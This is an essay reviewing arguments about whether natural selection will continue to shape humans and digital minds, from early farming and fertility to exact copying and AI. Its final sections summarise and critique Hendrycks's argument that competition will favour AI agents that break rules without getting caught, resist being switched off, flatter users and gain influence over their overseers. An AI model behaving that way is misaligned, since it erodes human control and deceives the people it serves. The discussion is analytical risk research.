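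The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi thinks "mistake" is the wrong word, because nobody made the decision.

The case against farming rests largely on skeletons. Children who are often hungry or ill grow less, so archaeologists use adult height as a rough measure of health. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations in Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline to a greater risk of famine, a narrower range of nutrients and more infection in permanent settlements. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe. They concluded that farming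 stunted growth there at first and that recovery took about 6,000 years.

In some regions, though, height stayed about the same or rose. Some of the less clear-cut cases involve wet-rice farming, which gives higher yields.

Ancestry is a bigger problem for the European evidence. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to estimate how tall people's genes would tend to make them. European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall, and genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. So where farmers replaced foragers, the skeletons would have become shorter even if every farmer's child ate well. The timing is also less clear-cut. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* covers 30,000 years in the central Mediterranean and finds that important changes in growth and diet came with the first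 farmers, but were part of trends that began millennia earlier and continued for millennia afterward.

Ancestry complicates comparisons of teeth less than comparisons of height. Hunger or illness in childhood can interrupt the growth of enamel and leave a permanent defect. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* describes such defects from the period when farming emerged in India. Early farmers in many places were probably less healthy than foragers, but in Europe height alone may exaggerate the difference.

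A group can be less healthy and still have higher fitness. According to the same review of Indian evidence, settled life shortens the interval between births, which favours population growth. Suppose forager women raised an average of 2.0 children to adulthood, and farming women, despite more illness, raised 2.2. The forager population would stay the same size, while the farming population would grow by a tenth every generation. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, there would be 45 times as many farmers as at the start.

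### Migration, adoption and violence

Farming could have spread without farmers multiplying if foragers had learned it from their neighbours. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* explains how archaeologists distinguish demic diffusion, in which farming populations move into new land, from cultural diffusion, in which hunter-gatherers join farming communities by marrying into them or adopting their way of life. Almost 50 years before that article, Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza had estimated that farming crossed Europe at about one kilometre a year, which matches the prediction of a pure migration model. At that speed the frontier moves only 25 kilometres in a generation, so few people would have noticed that farmers were taking over the continent.

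How fast farming spread can't tell us whether farmers migrated or foragers adopted farming, because a mixture of the two might produce the same speed. DNA helps, since foragers who learned to farm would have kept their own ancestry. In *The ancient cline of haplogroup K*, Isern, Fort and de Rioja (2017) examined DNA from 513 people of the early farming period for a genetic marker that the farmers carried and that their model assumes local foragers lacked. The marker becomes rarer with distance from Syria, where their simulated expansion began. This pattern fitted a model in which farmers moved across Europe and only occasionally mixed with foragers or taught them to farm.

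*Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* also finds that farmers mostly had children with other farmers and that few foragers took up farming. It notes that earlier studies had attributed from none to about 40% of the expansion's speed to foragers adopting farming. Some forager ancestry survived, whereas a model with no mixing would predict that it disappeared completely.

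It is much harder to tell how much of the replacement was violent. Genes can show that a band of foragers left few descendants, but not whether its members died in a raid, caught a disease or had fewer children than the farmers nearby. Early farmers could be violent. At Talheim, in Germany, archaeologists found a pit with the remains of 34 farmers killed around 5000 BC, many by blows from stone adzes. Because the victims were farmers, the site is better evidence of war among farmers than of war against foragers. Assadi gives fighting a large part in his account, but he may not need to, since farmers with 2.2 surviving children to the foragers' 2.0 would have replaced them eventually.

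The DNA evidence supports Assadi in one respect. In Europe, at least, the foragers were mostly outnumbered, so their opinion of farming had little effect on whether it spread. If farmers had mostly persuaded foragers to join them, the spread might have been a long series of free choices. But nobody knows what the foragers thought of farming. Assadi concedes in the interview that no early farmer left memoirs, and he calls his account only plausible. People who had just taken up farming might have been pleased to have larger families or a store of grain for the winter. The farming case is therefore good evidence that competition can transform the world without anyone deciding that it should, but weaker evidence that almost everyone would have refused.

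### The dream time

Life in rich countries doesn't look much like a contest for survival. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), put population growth at just over 1% a year and economic growth at about 3% over the previous three decades. At those rates average income doubles roughly every 35 years, and people can spend most of the increase on things that don't help them have descendants.

Hanson called this period the "dream time" in a 2009 essay, which he revisits in *Dreamtime Drift* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks our distant ancestors lived closer to subsistence and behaved more adaptively than we do, and that our distant descendants will too. Wealth protects us from our mistakes, so we can hold wildly false beliefs and still live long, happy lives.

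Assadi illustrates this with a fisherman living at subsistence, who can't afford to be wrong about where the fish are. A rich person's opinion about a rebellion in a distant country has almost no effect on how many children he raises. The fisherman probably has plenty of odd beliefs too, about water spirits for instance, but Assadi argues that odd beliefs can be useful. Caribou hunters in Canada used heated bones to divine where to hunt, and because the answers were effectively random, the caribou couldn't learn to avoid the hunters' favourite places. He admits that settling the matter would require listing everyone's beliefs and counting how many were adaptive.

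Bostrom describes the same period in terms of reproduction, as an "evolutionary disequilibrium" in which human desires are mismatched to a world with contraception. He thinks that if conditions stayed the same for long enough, selection would remove the mismatch, perhaps even by making people less interested in long educations. Population would then eventually grow to the limit of its resources, as Malthus argued.

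### Could large families bring growth back?

The Hutterites are the usual example of how this might happen. Bostrom's figure of nine children per woman is based on research from 1953 and 1985 and may be out of date. He also notes that the sect kept growing even though many members left. A woman with nine children has about 4.5 daughters, so if they all survive, the sect will grow as long as more than 22% of them stay and have equally large families.

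Genes may also affect family size. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, looked at its heritability, the proportion of the variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. Heritability was close to zero before the shift to small families, as expected if selection had already removed the genes for having fewer children. In modern low-fertility countries, estimates mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4. This may be because contraception lets people have only as many children as they want, so inherited differences in how much they want children now affect family size.

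The United Nations assumes that once a country has completed the shift to small families, its fertility will settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with an equation that breeders use for any heritable trait. They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution. If women have two children on average, the average child then grows up in a family with three children, because larger families contribute more children to the average. The gap is one child whatever the average. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 of that gap each generation, or 0.3 children every 30 years.

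That raised Collins and Page's median projection for world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and their projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. They cautioned that cultural or environmental changes could speed up the rise or slow it down.

Their equation has no term for a culture in which people want fewer and fewer children. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022) points out that it implies ever-rising fertility in countries that have completed the shift to small families, which isn't what happened in rich countries over the previous half century. It also gives an example of how a population can shrink even though it contains a fertile group whose children tend to take after their parents:

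- Women of the high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters become high-fertility adults.
- Women of the low-fertility type have 0.33 daughters each, and 25% of those daughters become high-fertility adults.

Each high-fertility woman leaves only 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 daughters like herself, and converts from the other group don't quite make up the loss. The population settles at about three-quarters high-fertility women and then shrinks by 1.3% a generation. So inheritance alone doesn't guarantee growth, but a small change in the numbers can reverse the result. If 85% of high-fertility women's daughters took after their mothers instead of 80%, the population would eventually grow. A sect whose women have nine children each is far above the threshold for growth.

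The more serious objection is that high-fertility groups are having fewer children too. Surveys from 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births, show fertility falling in all but two. In India, it fell in all 16 groups of women, defined by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Religious American women have more children than other American women, but family size fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

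These averages cover very large groups, however, so they wouldn't reveal a small sect with unusual habits. A group of one million that doubled every 20 years would pass eight billion after 260 years. Selection could therefore work through a single exceptional group, provided that the group kept up that growth throughout.

Hanson doubts that selection will reverse the decline soon. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on Overcoming Bias, he sees no sign that selection rescued the Greek and Roman empires during their long declines, and he is suspicious of the idea that it would start working now. One of the two economists behind the 2018 projection replied that the question was fair, but that anyone who expects a permanent decline has to explain how culture could keep cancelling an effect that builds up with every generation. Culture might do so if people kept inventing new reasons to have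 small families. Hanson's comparison with Rome is also inexact if the heritability of family size really was near zero before modern times.

### How long can growth continue?

Even with steady fertility, the dream time could end because income stops growing. If something grows by 1% a year for 10,000 years, it multiplies by

1.01^10,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁴³.

Settling space can't provide matter at that rate. If civilisation expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the volume it reached would grow as the cube of the time elapsed. Between the first year and the ten-thousandth, it would increase by a factor of 10,000³, or 10¹². Each cubic light-year would then have to support about 10³¹ times as much as before. (Bostrom gives the square of time instead of the cube, which is right for the new volume added each year.)

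Space starts to constrain growth long before year 10,000. A volume that grows as t³ has an annual growth rate of about 3/t, which falls to 1% after 300 years and to 0.03% after 10,000. From the fourth century onwards, anything that kept growing at 1% a year would have to fit more and more into each unit of volume.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's own version, which assumes a growth rate closer to today's. If the world economy kept doubling every fifteen years, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. The galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to produce about 10¹³⁰ times as much as the whole world does today.

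An economy can grow without using more atoms, though, since a better novel uses no more paper than a bad one. Cold Takes' *This Can't Go On* makes a similar argument that atoms limit growth, but Cold Takes admits that it was never meant as a mathematical proof. Assadi is more persuaded by an argument he associates with the engineer Eric Drexler. The laws of nature are fixed, so there is probably a best way to do most things, whether growing food or performing a calculation. As technology approaches the best way, further improvements become smaller. This seems more convincing for food and computing than for novels, but food matters more to people at subsistence.

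If output reached a ceiling but the population also stopped growing, people could stay rich indefinitely. A return to the Malthusian condition, in which average income is near subsistence, would also require some group to keep multiplying after everyone else has stopped. Assadi is unsure that human families will be that group. Digital minds seem likelier to him, since they would be very easy to copy and a few enthusiasts could do it without much support from the rest of society.

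### Constitutions, religions and nuclear power

Recent centuries offer plenty of evidence that choice and accident can have lasting effects, which challenges the assumption so far that modern freedom from competition is temporary. Assadi mentions political constitutions and many features of world religions, which have endured though they are not obviously the most competitive arrangements available. John Adams predicted in 1787 that American institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and they have lasted more than two centuries.

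Restricting nuclear power is his example of a practice that seems costly yet is widespread. Many countries restrict it more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. A country that relaxed the rules could use more energy while avoiding the medical bills and lost working days that pollution causes. If countries competed as fiercely as bacteria do, one might expect the restrictive ones to have fallen behind or changed their laws.

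Assadi replies that technology has been changing too quickly for selection to complete what biologists call a selective sweep, in which an advantageous variant spreads through a whole population. Suppose that countries with a particular practice produce 10% of the world's output, and that the practice makes their economies grow 1% a year faster than the others. After 50 years they produce about 15%. If a new technology then makes the practice useless, the sweep stops and another may begin. Assadi compares this to the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a criticism only if the next war will be different. Once technology stabilizes, a practice could keep its advantage long enough to take over.

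This is a reasonable explanation of why selection is hard to see, but it is hard to test. A world in which deliberate choice had permanently overridden competition would look much the same over two or three centuries. Assadi's examples also don't all support the same conclusion. A religion that encourages large families, or makes leaving difficult, may have lasted partly because of selection. Nuclear power is only one part of a country's economy, so the gain from better rules might be too small to detect even if technology stopped changing. The reply also depends on technological change eventually slowing down, so the argument about limits to growth matters more than it first appears.

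### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson agrees that selection on culture is currently weak, but he now thinks this is dangerous in itself. In his Overcoming Bias post *Our Big Oops*, he compares culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver notices the bends in time and the steering works. Culture likewise stays adaptive only if it has enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and in culture itself.

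Three hundred years ago, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, largely independent and reluctant to change. The environment changed slowly, and war, famine and disease regularly wiped out cultures that had adopted harmful habits, leaving their neighbours to take over. Since then, nation states have absorbed the peasant cultures, and the world's elites now share much the same norms. The economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists whose reasons for changing the culture have little to do with survival. Cultures now rarely die. The main form of selection left is differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

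He worries about norms that people follow because everyone around them does. He suspects that these have been getting less adaptive for a long time, and cites falling fertility as the clearest sign, with rising mental illness, drug addiction and overcomplicated law as less certain ones. He doesn't think this applies to technology or business practices, which individual firms can vary and which are improving faster than ever.

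"Cultural drift" is a slightly misleading name for this. In biology, drift is change through chance, and some of what Hanson describes fits that definition. But he also thinks wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and travel, and less war, religion and self-control. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that this change has a direction. In the Price equation, it belongs in the transmission term, because people are altering what they inherited without any one culture outbreeding the others.

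Cultural drift is therefore a third way the future could unfold, besides deliberate choice and competition. Nobody would have chosen where it leads, but while it lasts it isn't an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, because competition isn't driving it, though it could become one. Hanson projects that the world's population and economy will peak and decline, and that innovation will stop. He also projects that insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), which have been doubling about every twenty years, will dominate the world within a few centuries. He expects that they would then grow rich, become less insular and start drifting too.

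When readers of Overcoming Bias called this projection naive, Hanson said he had meant to signal that it was. He still thought it more likely than any other equally specific scenario. That isn't a very strong claim, because any detailed story about the next three centuries is unlikely. The projection also assumes that the sects will maintain their birth rates and retain most of their children as members while everything around them changes, including the economies they trade with.

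*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic essay, calls Hanson's prediction that innovation will end the weakest part of his argument. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer ideas. The economist Charles Jones, who built one of them, said that his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, think universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson allows that machines could replace the missing people if human-level AI became cheap soon enough. He doubted this would happen within 50 to 100 years, a view the essay calls pessimistic given recent progress.

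Other readers questioned whether births are the main form of selection left, since a norm can disappear while the people who held it live on. One reader gave the example of slavery, which lost acceptance even though most slaveholders' families survived. Hanson could answer that a norm may spread because elites admire it, even if it makes a society less likely to last. But he would then need to show that modern norms are harmful in that way. Low fertility is good evidence that one of them is, but for the others he has mostly listed things he thinks are going badly.

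## Would selection still act on agents that can copy themselves exactly?

People pass on their customs imperfectly, but a computer can copy a file exactly. If future agents are digital minds, every copy could start with the same abilities and goals as the original, even after many generations. Natural selection would then seem to have no variation to act on, so one might expect Darwinian evolution to end once such agents replace biological ones.

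### How much selection would there be?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) answered a prediction that selection will continue as long as resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He thought the prediction left out how much selection there would be. In his example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can a second gene that depends on it begin to spread. Complex adaptations therefore need faithful copying over many generations, frequent births, and large differences in reproduction that stay linked to the same traits.

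Firms compete and sometimes create new firms, but they copy themselves badly. Much of a firm's character comes from its leaders, and a new firm can't have a copy of its parent's chief executive. Suppose selection adds one point per generation to the average efficiency of an industry's firms, but new firms keep only half of their parents' advantage over an ordinary firm. The average is half a point above ordinary after one generation and three-quarters of a point after two, and it never gets more than one point above, however long selection continues.

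Bankruptcy still removes incompetent firms. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky, where stars that burn out early are rare. The surviving stars don't pass on their longevity to new ones, so nobody expects stars to contain intricate machinery for burning longer. He argues that firms have intricate features because people designed them, and that bankruptcy only weeds out some of the designs.

Yudkowsky's other case is the nanodevice, a hypothetical molecular machine that builds copies of itself. Nanodevices could copy their instructions perfectly, so they would lack variation. Their makers could encrypt the instructions so that changing one bit scrambles the whole message, and a mutant then wouldn't work at all. A device might still pass on an assembly error, such as a robot arm that lacks one atom and builds arms that lack the same atom. But such an error would barely change how fast the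 device reproduces. In his example, the altered device copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000.

Such a small advantage wouldn't have time to matter. The visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a single device and its copies would outnumber them after 266 doublings. By then the faster type would have gained about two parts in a million on the slower one. Once the devices had used up all the material, selection could continue only if old devices kept dying and making room for new ones. Yudkowsky thought that if nanodevices consumed the whole Earth, they might go through less than one further generation before the Sun died.

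His post doesn't discuss minds, but they would have a motive for accurate copying that molecular machines lack. An agent that wants to cure diseases has a reason to make sure its copies want the same, because copies with other goals would cure fewer diseases. It also has little use for random mutations, since it can look for improvements by thinking.

### The price of an exact copy

DNA copying makes about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A person inherits about six billion bases, so a child has around 60 new mutations. Computers can copy information far more accurately by storing it with some redundancy.

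The simplest method is to store every bit several times and take a majority vote. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. With three copies of a bit, the vote fails only if at least two are wrong, which happens about three times in a trillion. With nine copies, at least five have to be wrong:

126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁸.

If a mind took up 10¹⁵ bits, a computer could copy it nearly eight trillion times before an error would be expected. Practical error-correcting codes need much less storage than nine full copies. Bostrom suggests checking several times that a copy matches the original before running it. He thinks even biological creatures could avoid most mutations by scanning embryos and reproducing through cloning.

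The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a fault in the copying software damages all nine copies in the same way, voting among them won't correct the error. One reader of Yudkowsky's post called encryption a serious competitive handicap, because a device would have to keep decrypting its own instructions and couldn't adapt to new conditions. When another reader asked why a simple integrity check wouldn't be enough, a third answered that a machine could still work after a mutation disabled the check, but not after one broke the decryption routine.

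For digital minds, though, accuracy looks cheap enough that almost anyone who wanted it could have it. Random mutation probably would become negligible.

### What happens when copying is inexact

The Price equation's transmission term shows how copying accuracy affects the outcome of selection. In the earlier example with fitnesses of 1.2 and 1.0, perfect copying raised the trait's share from 50% to 54.5%. If 10% of the favoured type's copies lost the trait, its share would instead fall to about 49.1%.

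- The 50 individuals with the trait still leave 60 copies, but only 54 of these have it.
- The other type now has 50 + 6 = 56 members.
- The trait's share is 54 out of 110, or about 49.1%.

The covariance is still 0.05. The transmission term is the average of w times Δz, which is half of 1.2 × (−0.1), or −0.06. Adding the two gives −0.01, and dividing by the average of 1.1 copies gives a change of −0.009, so the favoured type loses ground even though it reproduces faster.

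If this continues, the trait's share doesn't fall to zero. When its share is p, the next generation's share is

1.08p / (1 + 0.2p),

because each individual with the trait leaves 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 copies that still have it. The share stops changing when 1 + 0.2p equals 1.08, which is at 40%. If only 1% of copies lose the trait, the share settles at 94%. If none do, it approaches 100%. If more than one copy in six loses the trait, it disappears altogether.

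Exact copying stops new random variants from arising, but it also lets selection among the existing variants run to completion.

### Three claims about the end of evolution

Someone who says that evolution will end with advanced agents could mean any of the following:

- No mutation: copying no longer produces random changes.
- No selection among existing types: the proportions of different kinds of agent stop changing because of differences in reproduction.
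- No cumulative adaptation: agents stop acquiring complex new features through a long series of selected changes.

Yudkowsky argues mainly against cumulative adaptation, and error correction supports the claim about mutation, but neither gives much reason to think selection among existing types will stop.

Bostrom expects that some people would make many copies of themselves even if it meant giving up leisure, and preventing mutation wouldn't remove them. If one mind in a billion doubled its numbers every generation while the rest only replaced themselves, its copies would make up half the population after 30 generations, provided there was room for them. That is well short of the 266 doublings that would exhaust the universe. Selection had no time to act on Yudkowsky's nanodevices because they reproduced at almost identical rates, but minds with different goals might reproduce at very different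 rates.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about the machines themselves. If nanodevices have a circuit that controls when they stop replicating, and one device produces offspring without a working circuit, its descendants could multiply without limit. This takes a single step of selection and creates no complex feature, but the consequences could be enormous. The reader added that a type of space colonist that was initially very rare could come to dominate the frontier in the same way.

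The shortage of generations after resources run out may also matter less for minds than for nanodevices. A mind needs a computer to run on, and the computer's owner could delete one mind and start another within seconds. The minds that owners preferred could therefore replace the others very quickly, even if the number of computers were fixed. If the minds owned their computers and nobody could take the computers away, replacement might stop.

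This kind of sorting doesn't contradict the claim about cumulative adaptation. Choosing one type out of a million supplies about 20 bits of information, equivalent to 20 yes-or-no decisions, while Yudkowsky says the complex features of firms take hundreds of bits to specify. Once only the fastest-growing type remains, selection stops because there is no variation left. The winner would be the best competitor in the original population, though perhaps a better design could easily beat it. But if that population included agents whose goals almost everyone else disliked, one round of sorting could be enough to leave those agents in control of the future.

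### New variants without mutation

Even without copying errors, a population of exact copies might not stay uniform for long. Bostrom expects new variants to come from learning and growing up, enhancements to a mind's abilities, new combinations of mental parts, and new ideas.

A mind that has worked for a year differs from the stored file it started as, and its owner can copy either version. If every new worker comes from the original file, it inherits neither what earlier workers learned nor any changes in their goals. Copying the most experienced worker passes on its skills along with any change in its goals. An owner under competitive pressure would often have good reason to do this, because the copies would need less training.

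Bostrom also imagines uploads that hire specialised modules for tasks such as arithmetic or language, and he warns that new combinations could behave in ways nobody predicted. If a mind has 20 modules and each comes in ten versions, there are 10²⁰ possible minds, even if every module is copied exactly. Parents' genes recombine in their children in a similar way, but people can't replace part of their genome with a stranger's whenever they like.

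Ideas can also spread between minds without changing the stored file. Encrypting the blueprint wouldn't stop them, just as it wouldn't stop the assembly errors in nanodevices that worried Yudkowsky. But a missing atom hardly affects how fast a device copies itself, while an idea such as "we should make more of ourselves" could greatly affect how fast a mind does.

Together, these sources of variety make the claim about mutation much less reassuring, because selection will have new differences to act on even if random errors are gone. But cumulative adaptation also requires those differences to last. A worker's skill or a combination of modules could last because a computer can copy it exactly, while a fashion that changes every week probably couldn't.

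### Redesign

Deliberate redesign makes cumulative adaptation much harder to rule out. Engineers, or the minds themselves, could add a complicated new feature in one step, copy it exactly and build the next feature on top of it. Yudkowsky describes humans as giving corporations thousand-bit "mutations", to which bankruptcy adds only a few bits. He argues from this that the complexity of firms comes from intelligence, with little contribution from selection.

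He seems right about where the complexity comes from, but the few bits that selection supplies could decide the direction of change. Suppose that each year engineers offer two equally sophisticated redesigns of a mind. One makes it kinder and the other makes it better at winning contracts, and firms that choose the second grow faster and hire more engineers. After 50 years, the engineers have done nearly all the inventing, and selection has supplied at most 50 yes-or-no decisions. Those decisions might explain why the minds are good at winning contracts and no kinder than before.

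The engineers could foresee this and refuse to let contracts decide. So neither redesign nor exact copying determines whether Darwinian competition will continue. That depends on whether the people or agents choosing the redesigns can safely choose one that competes less well. Assadi worries that under uncontrolled competition they couldn't. Digital minds would be easy to modify to suit their tasks, and a long series of useful modifications might gradually change their goals. He thinks an evolutionary future could come about this way.

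### What it would take to keep goals fixed

An agent could try to accept redesigns of its abilities while keeping its goals. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the work that people do, would make this feasible. They think institutions built on AGI could preserve detailed values and competently pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue only that this would be possible and don't predict that anyone will do it.

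The first requirement is a record of the goals that applies to situations nobody foresaw. Later generations have to argue over what a written constitution means. An institution with AGI could instead store whole minds and ask them how they would judge a new case. It could keep copies in many places and use error correction, so that only a worldwide disaster or deliberate action would destroy every copy.

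The institution also has to get its AI systems to act on the goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably, though they suspected that enough time and effort would produce a solution. If people build powerful AI without one, the world may end up run by systems with goals nobody intended. Those systems might be just as able to preserve their goals, so this failure wouldn't necessarily bring back Darwinian competition.

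An agent's goals also have to survive learning. If engineers can store the goals separately from the rest of its mind, the agent could learn new facts and skills without changing its goals, and protecting them would be as easy as protecting any other file. Human values seem instead to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences can change them. Minds like ours in this respect could undergo value drift even if every copy was perfect.

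Even a very small risk of an institution's goals changing at each upgrade adds up. To have a 90% chance of keeping its goals through a billion yearly upgrades, the institution would need a risk of about one in ten billion per upgrade if it could never reverse a change. Assadi points out that it might be able to reverse a change by resetting a system to an earlier state. AI systems also needn't age and die, so the institution could avoid the changes in values that come with each new human generation.

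Bostrom proposes "safety pacts" for agents that want to modify themselves. Before the change, an agent gives others it trusts the power to reverse the change if they conclude that its earlier self wouldn't have approved of the result. An upload could appoint a copy of itself as the overseer. This would help with changes that affect only the modified mind, but an overseer that is an exact copy shares the original's blind spots. An argument persuasive enough to corrupt one would probably corrupt the other. Majority voting among stored bits has the same weakness, because it works only when errors are independent.

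A cautious institution could also keep its AI systems away from experiences they might not handle well. Finnveden and colleagues think it would then sometimes have to accept worse solutions to problems, but could probably eliminate value drift from within. For outside threats, they assume the institution already has uncontested economic and military power. Its AI systems could vastly outnumber any opponents and watch them closely enough to stop a rebellion. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

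That assumption removes most of the competition that selection would need. Without it, selection can still act on agents with different goals, even if they all preserve those goals perfectly. If some agents reproduce faster than others, the goals of the fastest will spread, and more reliably than if copying sometimes changed them.

An agent with rivals also has to consider whether its precautions put it at a disadvantage. Error correction takes very few resources, but refusing useful upgrades or keeping systems away from new experiences could hold the agent back a lot, and a less careful rival might outgrow it. Whether an agent could both preserve its goals and stay competitive would depend largely on whether engineers can separate goals from everything else a mind learns. Finnveden and colleagues had only the human mind as an example of general intelligence, and it gives little reason to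 assume that engineers can do this.

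## Are today's AI systems evolving by natural selection?

Companies already copy, modify and retire AI models, and developers have published hundreds of thousands of modified versions. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this process meets the conditions for natural selection and will probably favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI is evolving more like farm animals than wild ones, because people decide which systems to copy. In 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher warned that people could soon lose control over which systems are copied.

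### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to build kind ones.

Hendrycks supports the first premise by going through Lewontin's conditions. He expects variation because armies, firms and individuals will want different systems. New systems inherit from earlier ones because developers often modify an existing model, and they reuse designs and data that worked before even when they train one from scratch. Systems reproduce at different rates because people adopt and imitate some and abandon others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer got a reputation for being slow and insecure, people left it for browsers such as Google Chrome, and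 Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

Boudry and Friederich accept that, in this minimal sense, AI systems are already evolving by natural selection.

Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. A million generations in 80 years would mean a new one every 42 minutes, which is plausible only if AI systems modify themselves or build their own successors. A company that replaces its main model three times a year would produce 240 generations in that time.

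The second premise needs an explanation of why firms and armies would choose selfish systems. Hendrycks imagines companies giving AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with restrictions. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a careless one tells it not to get caught. The second agent has all the first agent's options and some others, so it will tend to make more money. Suppose breaking a rule earns a firm $10,000 and regulators catch one violation in ten. The careless firm then profits on average from breaking the rule if the fine is less than $100,000.

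Competition also discourages supervision. A company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year may stop checking the ads, and later let the system control a bank account or hire staff. Rivals that keep checking have higher costs. Countries face similar pressure, because a government that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't.

Some traits could help a system spread without making it more useful. Hendrycks compares an AI that its owner can easily switch off with one so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be very inconvenient. The second is more likely to survive, even if nobody wanted it to be hard to switch off. He also expects systems to benefit from seeming useful, telling users what they want to hear and gaining influence over the people who decide whether to keep them.

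As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he compares Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with later systems. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but deep learning systems acquire abilities from data in ways their makers only partly understand. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but this supports only part of the argument, because a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

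Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, to mean behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. He says an AI that takes over a person's job often qualifies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. A power loom that put weavers out of work would meet the same standard. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish AI, but that finding is then weaker evidence that the selfish AI will resist human control.

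### Why cooperation might leave people out

Selection can favour cooperation, so Hendrycks considers whether any of the usual routes would protect people from more capable AI systems.

- Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because a raven can't do much in return, and he thinks advanced AI systems would see little benefit in cooperating with us.
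- Kinship would make AI systems favour one another. Hendrycks notes that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI, and we wouldn't want AI to treat us as we treat cows. (He states Hamilton's inequality the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect his point.)
- Group selection would favour mixed groups of people and AI only if people made those groups more successful. Otherwise groups made up entirely of AI would outcompete them.

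He also considers the hope that more intelligent systems will be more moral. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people when AI systems apply them, and the systems choose to act on them. A utilitarian AI might discover moral truths and act on them, but still conclude that replacing people with happier machines would increase total pleasure.

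These points agree with what biologists know about creatures that have nothing to offer in return. But AI systems currently depend on people for everything, because people own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide which models to run. Hendrycks's case against reciprocity applies only after that dependence ends, so the first part of his argument has to explain how it would end.

### Darwinian by degree

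Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's predictions. They use the idea of "Darwinian spaces", which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith introduced in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). A Darwinian space is like a graph with several axes, and a population's position on each shows how closely it resembles a textbook case of natural selection.

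One axis is copying accuracy, which should be high but not perfect. Another is how much reproductive success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A third is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning how far small changes in design produce small changes in fitness. Slime moulds are a less typical case because they don't clearly separate reproductive cells from the rest of the body. Most computer viruses are also less typical because they multiply but don't mutate.

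Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers take ideas from many sources at once, including competitors. A bacterium inherits mostly from one parent, although bacteria do sometimes exchange genes. Engineers can also make large changes in a single step. But Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent people direct the process. A rough comparison looks like this:

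| | Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic | Dogs | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | Mostly random mutation | Mutation and planned matings | Mostly deliberate redesign and training |
| Whom they inherit from | Mostly one parent | Two parents | Many earlier models, including rivals' |
| What determines which ones multiply | Survival | Breeders' choices | Developers' and customers' choices |

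In an appendix, Hendrycks says that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both kinds of selection meet Lewontin's conditions. But they accuse him of using this broad definition to show that AI is under selection, then drawing conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder.

### The comparison with domestication

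Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. People often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient as a result. This selection by people meets Lewontin's conditions just as well as selection among wolves does.

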